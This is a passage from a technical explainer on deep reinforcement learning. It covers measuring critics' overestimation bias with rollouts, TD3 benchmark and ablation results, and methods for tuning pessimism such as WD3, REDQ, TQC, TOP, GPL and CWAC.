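4. Compute the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and average it over several rollouts if the policy or the simulator is random.
5. Subtract the average return from the prediction. A positive difference is an overestimate.
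6. Record the mean and the standard deviation of these differences over all sampled states.

Anyone who reports a critic's bias should state which prediction it refers to. The walking robot that earns 1 per step and will fall after 69 more steps has a discounted return of 50. If the critics predict 52 and 48, Q₁ has a bias of +2, the minimum has a bias of −2 and the mean has none. TD3 trains its actor on Q₁ and uses the minimum in its targets. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the bias of the mean of all its critics.

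Step 2 must use the actor's own action, not the one stored in the replay buffer. In the one-state cart example, the critic's error averages to zero at any fixed force but is +0.125 at the force the actor picks, so a check on stored forces would find no bias. Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, build a method on this difference. They assume the critic is about right for stored actions and attribute the remaining error in the targets to the actor's choices.

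A low training loss cannot replace rollouts as a check on a critic's bias, because the critic's targets contain its own predictions. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), for example, the predictions of a critic trained on mathematics problems soon accounted for nearly all the variation in its bootstrapped targets, but policy training remained unstable. Training became more stable when the paper replaced those targets with the final reward of each attempt.

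### How many rollouts

Detecting a smaller bias takes more rollouts. Suppose the differences in step 5 have a standard deviation of 20 across states. With 100 independently drawn states, the average bias has a standard error of 2, which is enough to detect a bias of 5 or more. Detecting a bias of 1 takes about 1,600 states.

Published checks vary widely in how much data they collect. Fujimoto and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per measurement. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, one measurement can take as many simulator steps as their entire training run. *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (2021) needs less simulation. It collects 100 state-action pairs with the current policy, picks 20 of them and runs 20 rollouts from each. Cetin and Celiktutan ran ten evaluation episodes every 1,000 training steps and compared predictions with returns at each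 step of those episodes. Ten episodes of 1,000 steps give 10,000 differences, but these are far from independent because the returns from two neighbouring steps share almost all their rewards.

To estimate the average bias, one rollout from each of many states is more efficient than many rollouts from a few. Repeated rollouts help to estimate how much the bias varies between states, because randomness in the returns inflates the measured variation. If the true biases have a standard deviation of 5 and single returns from a state have a standard deviation of 10, the measured biases have a standard deviation of 11.2. Averaging 20 rollouts per state reduces this to 5.5. If the policy and simulator are deterministic, one rollout gives a state's exact return.

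Measuring a critic's bias requires several seeds and several points in training, because extra rollouts on one trained agent don't show what happens in other training runs. Cetin and Celiktutan recorded the bias in ten runs each of two SAC variants on three simulated tasks. It varied notably between tasks, variants and stages of training, and even between runs that differed only in random seed.

### Episodes that stop too early

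A rollout that ends in a fall has a complete return. If a time limit ends the rollout, the recorded return leaves out the later rewards that the critic's prediction includes.

For example, a robot that never falls might have a true value of 100 but be tested in episodes of 1,000 steps. The return from the first step falls only 0.004 short of the true value, but the return with 100 steps left falls 36.6 short. If the developer averages the returns from every step, the result is 90.1, so a perfect critic appears to overestimate by 9.9.

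This error can hide another. A program that wrongly treats the time limit as a fall trains its critic toward 91 instead of 100. That critic looks almost perfect when compared with truncated returns that average 90.1, although it is 9 too low.

The remedy is to run rollouts for long enough. For the robot, after 460 steps the missing rewards make up less than 1 percent of the value. *Realistic Actor-Critic* limits its rollouts to 1,500 steps, and *Learning to Locomote* gives 1,000 as the default limit in locomotion tasks. A developer could instead stop early and add the critic's prediction for the last state, but this would bring the critic's error into the return. If every prediction were too high by 10, the measured bias would be only 6.3 for a rollout cut after 100 steps.

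### Entropy and smoothing noise

SAC's target includes the entropy term −κ log π(a|s) for each action after the first, so an exact SAC critic doesn't match the discounted sum of rewards. The developer can add the same terms to the recorded return:

r₀ + Σ γ^t (r_t − κ log π(a_t|s_t)), with t starting at 1.

Cetin and Celiktutan make the equivalent correction to the critic's predictions.

The entropy term, often called a bonus, can be negative when actions are continuous. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Cetin and Celiktutan adjusted the weight κ to bring the policy's entropy close to −3. With κ = 0.1, the term would average −0.3 per step and lower the critic's predictions by about 30 in total. Without the correction, an exact critic would appear to underestimate by that amount.

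TD3 has a smaller mismatch of the same kind, because target smoothing trains its critics on the value of a slightly noisy policy. Adding the same clipped noise to every action after the first in the rollout removes this mismatch. Noise-free rollouts are still the right comparison for measuring how well the critic predicts the value of the policy the developer will deploy.

### Which states to sample

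Fujimoto and colleagues started their rollouts from states in the replay buffer, so they measured the critic's error across the states it trains on, including those that only older versions of the policy reached. Chen and colleagues started from the simulator's random initial states and measured the error in every state the current policy then visited. The two errors can differ considerably, so bias figures from the two designs aren't directly comparable.

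Sampling from the buffer can also be harder in practice, because restarting a simulator may require its full internal state. A buffer usually holds the policy's observations, so the program would have to save that state as well. Using states visited by the current policy avoids this problem.

### An average near zero

Suppose a critic is 20 too high in half the states and 20 too low in the other half. Its average bias is zero, yet it can steer the robot into the overrated half. A critic that is 5 too low everywhere has a worse average and ranks all the states correctly. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the standard deviation of the bias matters as much as its average. They also divide both by the absolute value of the average return, so that a bias of 5 counts for more when returns are 50 than when they are 500. (This scaling breaks down while returns are close to zero.)

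Their experiments include cases where the average bias alone would mislead. They compared their own algorithm, which has ten critics, with one that uses the plain average of the critics and with SAC at 20 updates per time step. The average bias was slightly closer to zero with plain averaging on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and with SAC on Humanoid, than with their algorithm. In both cases, though, the bias had a larger spread and the robot learned less well than with their algorithm.

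*SARC* (2023) uses the mean squared difference between return and prediction, so errors of opposite sign can't cancel. This measure equals the squared average bias plus the squared standard deviation, so it is 400 for the first critic above and 25 for the second. It doesn't show the direction of the error, so it works best alongside the average bias.

A small spread doesn't guarantee that the actor chooses the right action either. Both critics in the one-state cart example overestimate by 0.125 at the chosen force, so the standard deviation is zero, but the force is wrong in both cases. The measurement covers only actions the policy takes, while the actor's mistake comes from the critic's slope around them. A few rollouts that begin with a slightly different action can reveal the slope error. For the critic with k = +0.5, reducing the force from 0.25 to 0.15 lowers the prediction by 0.01,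 while the true value rises by 0.04.

### The bias plots of 2018

Fujimoto and colleagues applied the check to Hopper and to Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, over a million training steps. They compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes. On both tasks, DDPG and the variant modelled on Double DQN clearly overestimated value, by similar amounts. The variant with two actors and two critics overestimated less, and the twin-critic minimum greatly reduced the overestimation.

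The samples were large enough for this conclusion. If the true values varied between states with a standard deviation of 30, the averages of two independent samples of these sizes would differ by only about 1 by chance. However, the plots show only averages, so they don't reveal whether there were still both overestimates and underestimates when the minimum was used. They also leave out HalfCheetah and Ant, the two tasks where the minimum's effects on performance differed most.

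### The benchmark results

TD3's main results came from seven simulated tasks, with ten trials of a million steps each. The score is the highest average return an algorithm reached during training. TD3 outscored the best competing algorithm from other groups on each of four tasks: 9,637 to 3,306 on HalfCheetah, 3,564 to 2,997 on Hopper, 4,683 to 3,318 on Walker2d, and 4,372 to 1,822 on Ant.

Much of the HalfCheetah gap comes from retuning rather than from the minimum. Fujimoto and colleagues retuned DDPG, with changes such as a higher actor learning rate and larger batches, and this alone raised its score from 3,306 to 8,577. On Ant, the same retuning lowered the score from 1,005 to 889.

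The abstract's claim that TD3 outperformed the state of the art on every task is slightly too strong. Several algorithms matched TD3's 1,000 points on the inverted pendulum, and the original DDPG scored 9,356 on the double pendulum against TD3's 9,337. The comparison with SAC is also out of date. It used an early version without the twin-critic minimum and trained it with one update per step instead of the four its developers used. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the later version, which uses the minimum, was competitive with TD3 on most tasks.

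### What the ablations isolate

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the effect of each TD3 component by removing it from the full algorithm and by adding it to the retuned DDPG. The scores below are average returns over the last ten evaluations, again from ten trials of a million steps each.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
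| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| Retuned DDPG with delayed updates | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |
| Retuned DDPG with smoothing | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |
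| Two actors and two critics | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN variant | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

On Ant, the minimum accounts for nearly all of TD3's advantage. Removing it cut the return by 80 percent, and adding it alone to the retuned DDPG brought the return to 91 percent of the full algorithm's. The pattern is similar but weaker on Walker2d.

On Hopper, the minimum is much more effective with the other components than alone. Adding it alone raised the return only from 1,062 to 1,134, but removing it from the full algorithm lowered the return by 1,467. Delayed updates and smoothing also did little alone, and removing either lowered the return by about 900.

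On HalfCheetah, by contrast, removing the minimum raised the return by 260. This is probably noise. The ablation scores have no error bars, but if trials varied as much as in the benchmark, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 380. Adding the minimum alone lowered the return by 1,931, about five times that error. Since the minimum made little difference when delay and smoothing were also used, those two components seem to offset most of the loss it causes on this task.

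The Double DQN variant scored highest on HalfCheetah, although it overestimated about as much as DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d. Either overestimation does little harm on HalfCheetah or it is small there, and we can't tell which without a bias measurement on that task. On Ant, the four ways of building the target rank in the same order by return as they did by how much they reduced overestimation on other tasks, with returns rising from 850 for a single critic to 4,185 for the minimum. This is consistent with overestimation being the problem on Ant. But the minimum also penalises disagreement between the critics, so comparing returns with and without it can't separate the two effects.

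Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the full algorithm beat every other combination on most tasks. In the table, it has the highest score on two of the four tasks, Hopper and Ant. Later work also found that a component's value depends on the others. When Chen and colleagues trained SAC's critics 20 times per step, updating the actor less often than the critics always improved returns. With their ten critics, the same delay helped on Hopper and Humanoid but slightly hurt performance on Walker2d and Ant.

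### Warning signs during training

Some signs of a failing critic can be detected without rollouts. For example, the walking robot's value can't exceed 100, so any higher prediction must be an overestimate (in SAC, after allowing for the entropy term). The average size of the predictions, |Q|, is also available at every update without extra computation.

Such signs matter most at a high replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per environment step. More updates let the agent learn more from each step, but they also give the critic more chances to amplify its errors. On Ant, SAC improved slightly when Chen and colleagues raised the ratio from 1 to 5 or 10, but became much worse at 20. Both the average bias and its spread grew and became less stable as the ratio rose.

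In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether |Q| can give early warning of this failure. The study covers 612 runs of SAC and TD3 on five simulated tasks. Its SAC critics use the twin-critic minimum, so the failures it describes occurred despite that protection. The networks were deliberately hard to keep stable, with layers 2,048 units wide, batches of 2,048 and no normalization.

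A program called the guard stopped any run whose critic loss exceeded 100 million or whose |Q| exceeded a million. The loss nearly always reached its limit first, when |Q| was in the hundreds of thousands. In a typical Walker2d run, the average return never exceeded about 450, so these Q-value predictions were hundreds of times too large.

At a replay ratio of 4, runs that differed only in their seed ended differently. The guard stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs within 80,000 steps, and 11 of 32 Ant runs. Bu and colleagues then looked for a signal in the first 15,000 steps that distinguished the stopped runs from the others. Their signal, g, is the slope of a line fitted to log₁₀|Q| between steps 5,000 and 15,000. For example, a g of 0.164 per thousand steps means that |Q| grows by about 46 percent every thousand steps.

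Runs with a higher g tended to fail sooner. Among pairs of runs where one is known to have failed first, ranking by g gave the right order for 78 percent on Walker2d and 98 percent on Ant, compared with 50 percent by chance. At step 15,000, |Q| still had to grow by a median factor of 122 on Walker2d and 389 on Ant before failure. The value of |Q| at that step predicted failure about as well as its slope, so a developer can compare that one number across seeds. Extending the early slope as a straight line doesn't predict when a run will fail, because growth slows down. On Walker2d, the line reached the failure level a median of 32,000 steps too early.

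Bu and colleagues also tested a more familiar warning sign, the share of dormant units (those that have stopped responding to their inputs), and found that it predicted failure no better than chance. On HalfCheetah at a replay ratio of 16, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, yet |Q| stayed in the hundreds, returns kept rising through 60,000 steps, and the guard didn't stop any runs.

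### The test on fresh seeds

The researchers fixed the time window for g after the first 32 Walker2d runs, so later runs are a fairer test. In the first 32, g ranked a run that failed within 80,000 steps above one that didn't 88 percent of the time. The figure was 72 percent in the second group of 32 and 75 percent in 28 further runs. So g still helps separate failing runs from surviving ones on new seeds, but on Walker2d it does so less well than the first runs suggested.

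They then used g to stop runs automatically, with a threshold set on the earlier 64 runs. They trained 21 new Walker2d seeds twice, once with the automatic stop and once without it to show what would have happened otherwise. The rule stopped four runs that would have survived and missed one that failed. Even after subtracting the full 80,000 steps for each mistaken stop, it saved 130,085 steps, a quarter of what perfect foresight would have saved.

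This is too little to recommend the automatic stop in most projects. Setting the threshold took about 4.5 million training steps, and by the study's estimate it would take 584 further runs to save that many. A threshold 5 percent lower would have turned the saving on the original Walker2d runs into a loss, and Ant's threshold would have stopped 57 of the 64. The runs among those 64 that were above the threshold later reached best returns about as high as the others', always after step 15,000. A developer who keeps the best policy from each run would therefore lose some good policies by stopping those runs.

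The warning also has narrower support for TD3 than for SAC. The guard stopped none of 32 TD3 runs at replay ratios of 4 and 8. It stopped some Walker2d runs at 16, but g was indistinguishable from chance there. Failures were also more common with larger networks and batches. In SAC runs on Walker2d at a ratio of 16, none of the 24 with ordinary layers of 256 units and batches of 256 failed within 40,000 steps, whereas all ten with the large networks and batches had failed by 30,000.

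The claim in the study's title, that growing |Q| is not recoverable, is stronger than the evidence. The guard ends every run it flags, so the study can't show whether those runs would have recovered. In four unflagged Ant runs that continued to 200,000 steps, |Q| reached between about 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell more than tenfold, although in three of them it was rising again at the end. The guard can also miss a failure. In one HalfCheetah run that never triggered it, |Q| climbed to 6,240 and the return ended below half its earlier best.

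### Layer normalization on Walker2d

Limiting the size of the critic's gradients did not prevent these failures, so Bu and colleagues tried layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer of the critic to a standard range. They ran each of 32 new Walker2d seeds twice at a replay ratio of 4, once with normalization and once without. The guard stopped 17 of the 32 runs without normalization and none of the runs with it. In 31 of the 32 pairs, |Q| grew less early in training with normalization.

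The policies trained with the stable, normalized critics were worse. In the 15 pairs where neither run failed, the median return near the end was 85 with normalization and 252 without. These low returns come from the first 80,000 steps of training, and the trial doesn't show whether the normalized runs would have caught up later. Normalization also didn't make the critics accurate. Their |Q| typically peaked at about 5,200, far below the ordinary critics' 182,000 but still much too large for returns of around 90.

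## Setting how pessimistic the critics are

In Bu and colleagues' SAC runs, the critics still overestimated by factors of hundreds despite taking the minimum. Other researchers have measured TD3 predictions that settle below the actual returns. Both can happen because the minimum lowers each target by an amount that depends on how much the two critics disagree, and that amount may be smaller or larger than the overestimation.

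### The size of the downward push

The smaller of two numbers is their mean minus half the gap between them:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

The minimum therefore lies below the mean by half the gap. To estimate the average gap, suppose the two critics' errors have a joint normal distribution with the same average, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ. (This σ is unrelated to TD3's smoothing noise.) The difference between the errors is then also normal, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ√(2(1−ρ)). The absolute value of such a variable averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Half of that is

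shortfall = σ √((1−ρ)/π).

He and Hou (2020) proved in *Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* that the shortfall is 0.56σ when the two critics' errors are independent. It falls to 0.40σ when the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.18σ when the correlation is 0.9.

Bootstrapping multiplies the shortfall, because each target contains a prediction that the critics learned from earlier lowered targets. If the same shortfall recurs at every step and the episode never ends, the total is γ/(1−γ) times its size, or 99 times for γ = 0.99. Take the walking robot that never falls, and suppose the errors are independent with σ = 0.1. The minimum is then 0.056 too low at each step, and the critics settle at the value V that satisfies

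V = 1 + 0.99 (V − 0.056).

The solution is 94.4, although the true value is 100. With a correlation of 0.9 it would be 98.2.

This calculation assumes that the critics fit their targets exactly, that σ and ρ are the same in every state, and that the critics keep disagreeing. For a robot that will fall after 69 more steps, the multiplier is only about half as large. In the convergence proof, which uses finite tables, the gap between the critics closes and the shortfall disappears, but neural networks can keep disagreeing about actions missing from the replay buffer.

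He and Hou write that underestimation, unlike overestimation, does not propagate through the updates. Fujimoto and colleagues' argument supports this for individual actions, since the actor avoids an action that looks worse than the alternatives. But if the minimum lowers every action's value by the same amount, the actor cannot avoid the underestimation, and it propagates from one target to the next.

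### When the net bias stays positive

The shortfall is measured from the critics' average prediction, which may itself be too high. Saglam, Mutlu and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that errors with an average of zero would rule out the overestimation that the minimum is there to correct. They also reject independence, because both critics learn from the same replay buffer. If both critics overrate the actor's choice by m on average, the expected error of the minimum is

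m − σ √((1−ρ)/π).

With m = 1 and σ = 4, the net bias is −0.6 at a correlation ρ of 0.5 and +0.3 at 0.9. The net bias is negative only if σ is larger than m√(π/(1−ρ)), which is 1.8m for independent errors and 5.6m at a correlation of 0.9.

In TD3 the actor is trained to maximize Q₁ alone, so Q₂ won't necessarily overrate the same action. If Q₂ is right on average, the minimum can't be too high on average, because it never exceeds Q₂. A positive net bias therefore requires errors that both critics share. This can happen because the critics train on the same targets, so both learn any overestimate in a target. The resulting correlation raises Q₂'s average error and narrows the gap between the critics, so taking the minimum lowers the estimate by less.

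TD3 can shift from overestimating values to underestimating them during training. In He and Hou's ten runs on a simulated Ant, it greatly overestimated at first and then underestimated for a long period. Saglam and colleagues found the same shift on several tasks. The underestimation levelled off on BipedalWalker and LunarLander but kept growing on the others. They attribute the growth to rewards that vary more as the agent explores. Their measurement may exaggerate the underestimation, because they compared Q₁'s predictions for randomly selected state-action pairs with the returns of the current policy. If those pairs contained older, worse actions, even an accurate critic's predictions would have seemed too low.

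### From the minimum to an adjustable penalty

For two critics, half the gap is also their standard deviation, if the formula divides by the number of critics N. The minimum is therefore one setting of a more general rule,

y = r + γ (mean − β × standard deviation),

with a pessimism coefficient β of 1. For the earlier predictions of 52 and 48, β = 1 gives 48, β = 0.5 gives 49 and β = 0 gives the plain mean, 50. Values above 1 are more pessimistic than TD3, and negative values are optimistic.

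In the example with m = 1 and σ = 4, the bias of a single target is zero at β = 0.63 if the correlation is 0.5, and at β = 1.40 if it is 0.9. A developer doesn't know m, σ or the correlation in advance, and all three can change during training. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose β or its equivalent.

Published values of β are not always on the same scale. The sample formula for the standard deviation divides by N − 1, which gives 2.83 instead of 2 for predictions of 52 and 48, so the minimum corresponds to β = 0.71. Cetin and Celiktutan multiply β by the gap between the predictions, so the minimum corresponds to β = 0.5. Some papers add the penalty term instead of subtracting it; *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023), for instance, lists a pessimism of −1.0 for one method.

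The effect of β also depends on the number of critics. If the errors are independent and normal, the standard deviation (dividing by N) averages 0.56σ for two critics and 0.92σ for ten. Going from two critics to ten with β = 1 therefore makes the estimate considerably more pessimistic, and β would have to drop to 0.61 to subtract the same amount on average. Cetin and Celiktutan use the average gap between pairs of critics because its expected size doesn't depend on the number of critics.

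### Weighting the minimum and the mean

He and Hou's algorithm, WD3 (Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient), mixes the minimum with the mean:

y = r + γ [ β min(Q₁′, Q₂′) + (1−β) (Q₁′ + Q₂′)/2 ].

With two critics, the minimum is the mean minus one standard deviation, so this β equals the pessimism coefficient. He and Hou set it to 0.45 on all eight tasks. In the robot example with predictions of 52 and 48, the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × 49.1 = 49.6, compared with 48.5 in TD3.

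In their 2020 experiments, they trained each version for a million steps with ten seeds. The table gives average returns for some of the settings on the four larger tasks.

| β | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2,811 | 2,617 | 2,114 | 1,760 |
| 0.45 | 2,868 | 2,631 | 2,116 | 1,943 |
| 0.50 | 2,964 | 2,262 | 2,215 | 1,798 |
| 0.75 | 3,042 | 2,286 | 1,979 | 1,626 |
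| 1 (TD3) | 2,742 | 2,359 | 1,851 | 1,674 |

On each task, some value of β below 1 beat TD3, but the best value varied by task, from 0.45 to 0.75. The finer differences are hard to trust because on HalfCheetah the return fell by 369 when β rose from 0.45 to 0.50, a change that should barely affect the targets. The results support trying less pessimism than TD3 on these tasks, but they don't show that 0.45 is best.

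A fixed β also can't adapt to a bias that changes sign during training. Saglam and colleagues therefore draw β uniformly at random between a lower bound and 0.5 for every update. The lower bound falls from 0.5 to 0.05 over training, so the average β falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. They also mix the minimum with Q₁ instead of the mean. They describe the method as parameter-free, but it still requires choosing the two bounds and the schedule. The schedule also lowers β whether or not the critics are underestimating.

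The upper bound of 0.5 comes from a three-critic method by the same group, described in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (Saglam, Duran and colleagues, 2021). The method takes the larger of two critics' predictions, then the smaller of that number and the third critic's prediction. If the errors are independent and equally distributed, the estimate falls short by 0.28σ on average, half as much as with the ordinary minimum. Averaging the minimum of two critics with one of those critics gives the same shortfall without a third network.

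### More critics

Pessimism also increases if the minimum covers more critics. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, worked this out for discrete actions. Their algorithm keeps N estimates of each action's value, finds the lowest estimate for each action, and builds the target from the action whose lowest estimate is highest:

y = r + γ max_a′ min_i Q_i(s′,a′).

At each step, it picks one of the N estimators at random and trains that one on a separate batch, which keeps the estimators' errors nearly independent.

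Lan and colleagues calculated the average bias for n actions of equal true value, with independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. It is γε(1 − 2t), where

t = n! / [ (n + 1/N)(n − 1 + 1/N) … (1 + 1/N) ].

For N = 1 this reduces to Thrun and Schwartz's upper limit for ordinary Q-learning. As N grows, the bias approaches −γε. The values below are in units of γε.

| Estimates (N) | 4 actions | 8 actions |
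|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.60 | +0.78 |
| 2 | +0.19 | +0.40 |
| 3 | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| 4 | −0.24 | −0.06 |

With two estimates, the target is still too high on average for both four and eight actions. The maximum over more actions is more likely to select a large overestimate, so the bias is closest to zero with three estimates for four actions and with four estimates for eight actions.

Lan and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, where a car has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, and added noise to the reward of −1 per step. All the algorithms did about equally well when the noise was small. At a noise level of σ = 50, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, while Maxmin Q-learning stayed much more stable. In tests with neural networks on seven games, they selected N from 2 to 9 and reported the best setting, so N still needs tuning.

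In an actor-critic algorithm, changing the number of critics, N, adjusts pessimism only in coarse steps. For independent normal errors, the expected minimum is 0.56σ below the mean with two critics, 0.85σ with three and 1.54σ with ten. No choice of N gives a value between 0.56σ and 0.85σ, whereas β can be set to any value.

### Random pairs from an ensemble

Chen and colleagues separated the number of critics from the amount of pessimism. Their algorithm, REDQ (randomized ensembled double Q-learning), trains N critics but takes the minimum over only M of them, which it draws at random for each update. Its target is

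y = r + γ [ min over the M critics of Q_i′(s′,a′) − κ log π(a′|s′) ],

and all N critics learn from it. The usual setting is N = 10 and M = 2. If N and M are both 2, the method is similar to clipped double Q-learning, as *Reinforcement learning* notes.

Suppose four critics predict 46, 48, 52 and 54. The minimum of all four is 46, but the minimum of a random pair averages 47.7, which is the mean of 50 minus half the average gap within a pair. REDQ with M = 2 is therefore, on average, as pessimistic as Cetin and Celiktutan's penalty with β = 0.5. Adding critics doesn't change the expected pessimism as long as their errors have the same spread, but it makes the results depend less on any one network's errors. To increase the pessimism, a developer raises M.

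REDQ was designed to limit the overestimation that comes with a high replay ratio. Cetin and Celiktutan compared it with a two-critic SAC at 20 updates per step. After 100,000 steps, REDQ's average return was 3,160 on Ant and 1,460 on Humanoid, against 482 and 493 for SAC. SAC scored slightly higher on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Since both algorithms take the minimum of two predictions in each target, REDQ's advantage on Ant and Humanoid probably comes from its larger ensemble and not from a more pessimistic rule. Training REDQ's ten critics takes a lot of computation, as *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out.

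### Dropping the highest quantiles

An ordinary critic predicts one number, the expected return. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) introduced TQC (truncated quantile critics), whose critics each predict a set of possible returns that represent the quantiles of a distribution. TQC pools the predictions of all its target critics for the next state, sorts them and drops the highest few. Each remaining prediction z contributes a value

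r + γ ( z − κ log π(a′|s′) )

to the target distribution, and every critic learns that distribution's quantiles.

For example, one critic might predict returns of 40, 48, 52, 56 and 64, and the other 36, 44, 48, 52 and 60. Their averages are 52 and 48, and all ten predictions together average 50. Dropping the highest prediction lowers the average to 48.4, close to the twin-critic minimum of 48, and dropping the highest two lowers it to 47. When critics have more quantiles, dropping one changes the average less, so pessimism can be adjusted much more finely than by adding or removing a critic.

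TQC also lowers the value when the critics agree. If both predicted the returns from 40 to 64, the minimum would leave their average at 52, but dropping the highest of the ten predictions would lower it to 50.7. TQC can therefore reduce an error that both critics share, which the minimum can't. But it lowers the value more when the range of predicted returns is wider, even if that range comes from real randomness in the task and the critics have predicted it correctly.

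*Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that TQC is sensitive to the number of quantiles it drops and that the best number differs between environments.

### Choosing β from returns

TOP (Tactical Optimism and Pessimism), which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts β during training. It chooses between β = 0 and β = 1 with a bandit, a simple learning algorithm that repeatedly picks one of a few options and gets feedback only on the one it picked. The feedback depends on the returns of recent episodes, so the bandit more often picks the option with better returns. TOP uses the chosen β in both the critics' targets and the actor's objective, as *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) notes.

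The bandit optimizes for a high return, which is the developer's goal, and doesn't require an estimate of the critics' bias. Its feedback is noisy, though, because an episode's return partly reflects earlier choices of β. A change in β alters the actor's objective immediately, but its effect on the critics' values spreads much more slowly through bootstrapping.

### Fitting β to the critics' errors

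Cetin and Celiktutan's method, GPL (Generalized Pessimism Learning), tries to remove the bias directly. It starts from their assumption that the critics are about right for stored actions, so that a systematic difference between targets and predictions indicates an error in the targets. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, the update is

β ← β + η × average of (y − Q(s,a)),

where η is a small step size. If the targets average 50.4 and the predictions for the stored actions average 50, β rises and lowers the next targets. If the targets are below the predictions, β falls. The algorithm already computes these differences to train the critics, so the extra cost is trivial.

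In Cetin and Celiktutan's 2021 experiments, with five seeds and 20 updates per step, SAC with GPL reached an average return of 5,155 on Humanoid after 100,000 steps, compared with 1,460 for REDQ. On Ant, SAC with GPL reached 4,933 and REDQ reached 3,160. GPL's critics also used a different network design, with layer and spectral normalization, but Cetin and Celiktutan report that it accounted for a relatively small part of the improvement.

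GPL's signal can disappear while the bias remains. In the earlier example, the minimum made the critics settle at 94.4 for a robot whose true value is 100. Their targets then also average 94.4, so the average difference between targets and predictions is zero and β does not change. β can also rise when nothing is wrong, because correct targets are higher than the critics' older predictions while the policy is improving. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that bias can pass from the targets into the critics and undermine the estimate, but they found in practice that GPL worked well with different starting values of β.

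GPL did less well in a later comparison, *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), which tested 64 designs of SAC on 14 tasks from two benchmarks, at low and high replay ratios. The designs combined the twin-critic minimum, TOP or GPL with techniques that stabilise the networks themselves. GPL was the least robust of the methods on both benchmarks. Of the three critic methods, TOP stood out, doing particularly well on the DeepMind Control tasks. These results suggest that a small bias signal is not a reliable substitute for observing returns, at least across such varied tasks.

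### Random pessimism in CWAC

Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) published CWAC (Collaborative Weighting Actor-Critic) in July 2026, in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Each of its two critics predicts a mean return Q and a standard deviation σ. The algorithm draws a random number ε from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance μ, and computes

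Z = Q − |ε| σ.

The target uses the smaller of the two critics' Z values, so this penalty comes on top of the twin-critic minimum. The actor also maximises Z instead of Q. At the default μ of 0.8, the penalty averages 0.71σ but ranges from near zero to about twice that. The 0.71 corresponds to β but isn't comparable with TD3's value, because σ here is the uncertainty each critic predicts, while in TD3 it is the disagreement between the two critics.

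CWAC also gives less weight in training to stored steps with a high predicted σ, on the grounds that large errors there are often noise. On six Gym tasks with ten seeds, the full method had an average return of 5,792, against 4,127 for SAC and 4,358 for TD3. When Gao and colleagues added it to TD3, returns improved on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid and stayed about the same on the other three tasks. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the weighting.

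A sensitivity test on Walker2d gives more direct evidence about pessimism. Training was stable for μ between 0.6 and 1.2 but became unstable at 1.4. The average penalty was 0.62σ to 0.87σ across the stable range and 0.94σ at the unstable setting. A penalty slightly above the stable range was therefore enough to make training unstable, but the test doesn't establish where the limit lies on other tasks.

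Gao and colleagues illustrate excessive pessimism with two actions whose true values are 1 and 2. The critic overestimates these values by 0.01 and 0.1, and the penalties are 0.01 and 0.5. The adjusted values are therefore 1.0 and 1.6, which keeps the actions in the correct order, although Gao and colleagues state that the worse action now looks better. The penalty on the better action would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the order. Pessimism can still make a worse action look better, but only when the difference in penalties is larger than the difference in the critic's estimates.

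### Learning from a fixed dataset

The agents discussed so far can test their estimates by acting on them. If the walking robot's critics overestimate the value of a long stride, the robot tries it, falls, and stores the result, and the next updates lower the estimate. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset, such as records of human driving, never gets this correction. Its critics can keep overestimating the value of an action that rarely appears in the data, and its actor will keep choosing that action.

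Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, explains the standard remedy, which subtracts an uncertainty term from each estimate:

Q_low(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − λ U(s,a).

When values are stored in a table, U is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the dataset contains that action in that state. Suppose λU is 10/√n. An action with 10,000 records and an estimate of 50 drops to 49.9, while an action with four records and an estimate of 53 drops to 48. The agent chooses the first action, even though the second may be better.

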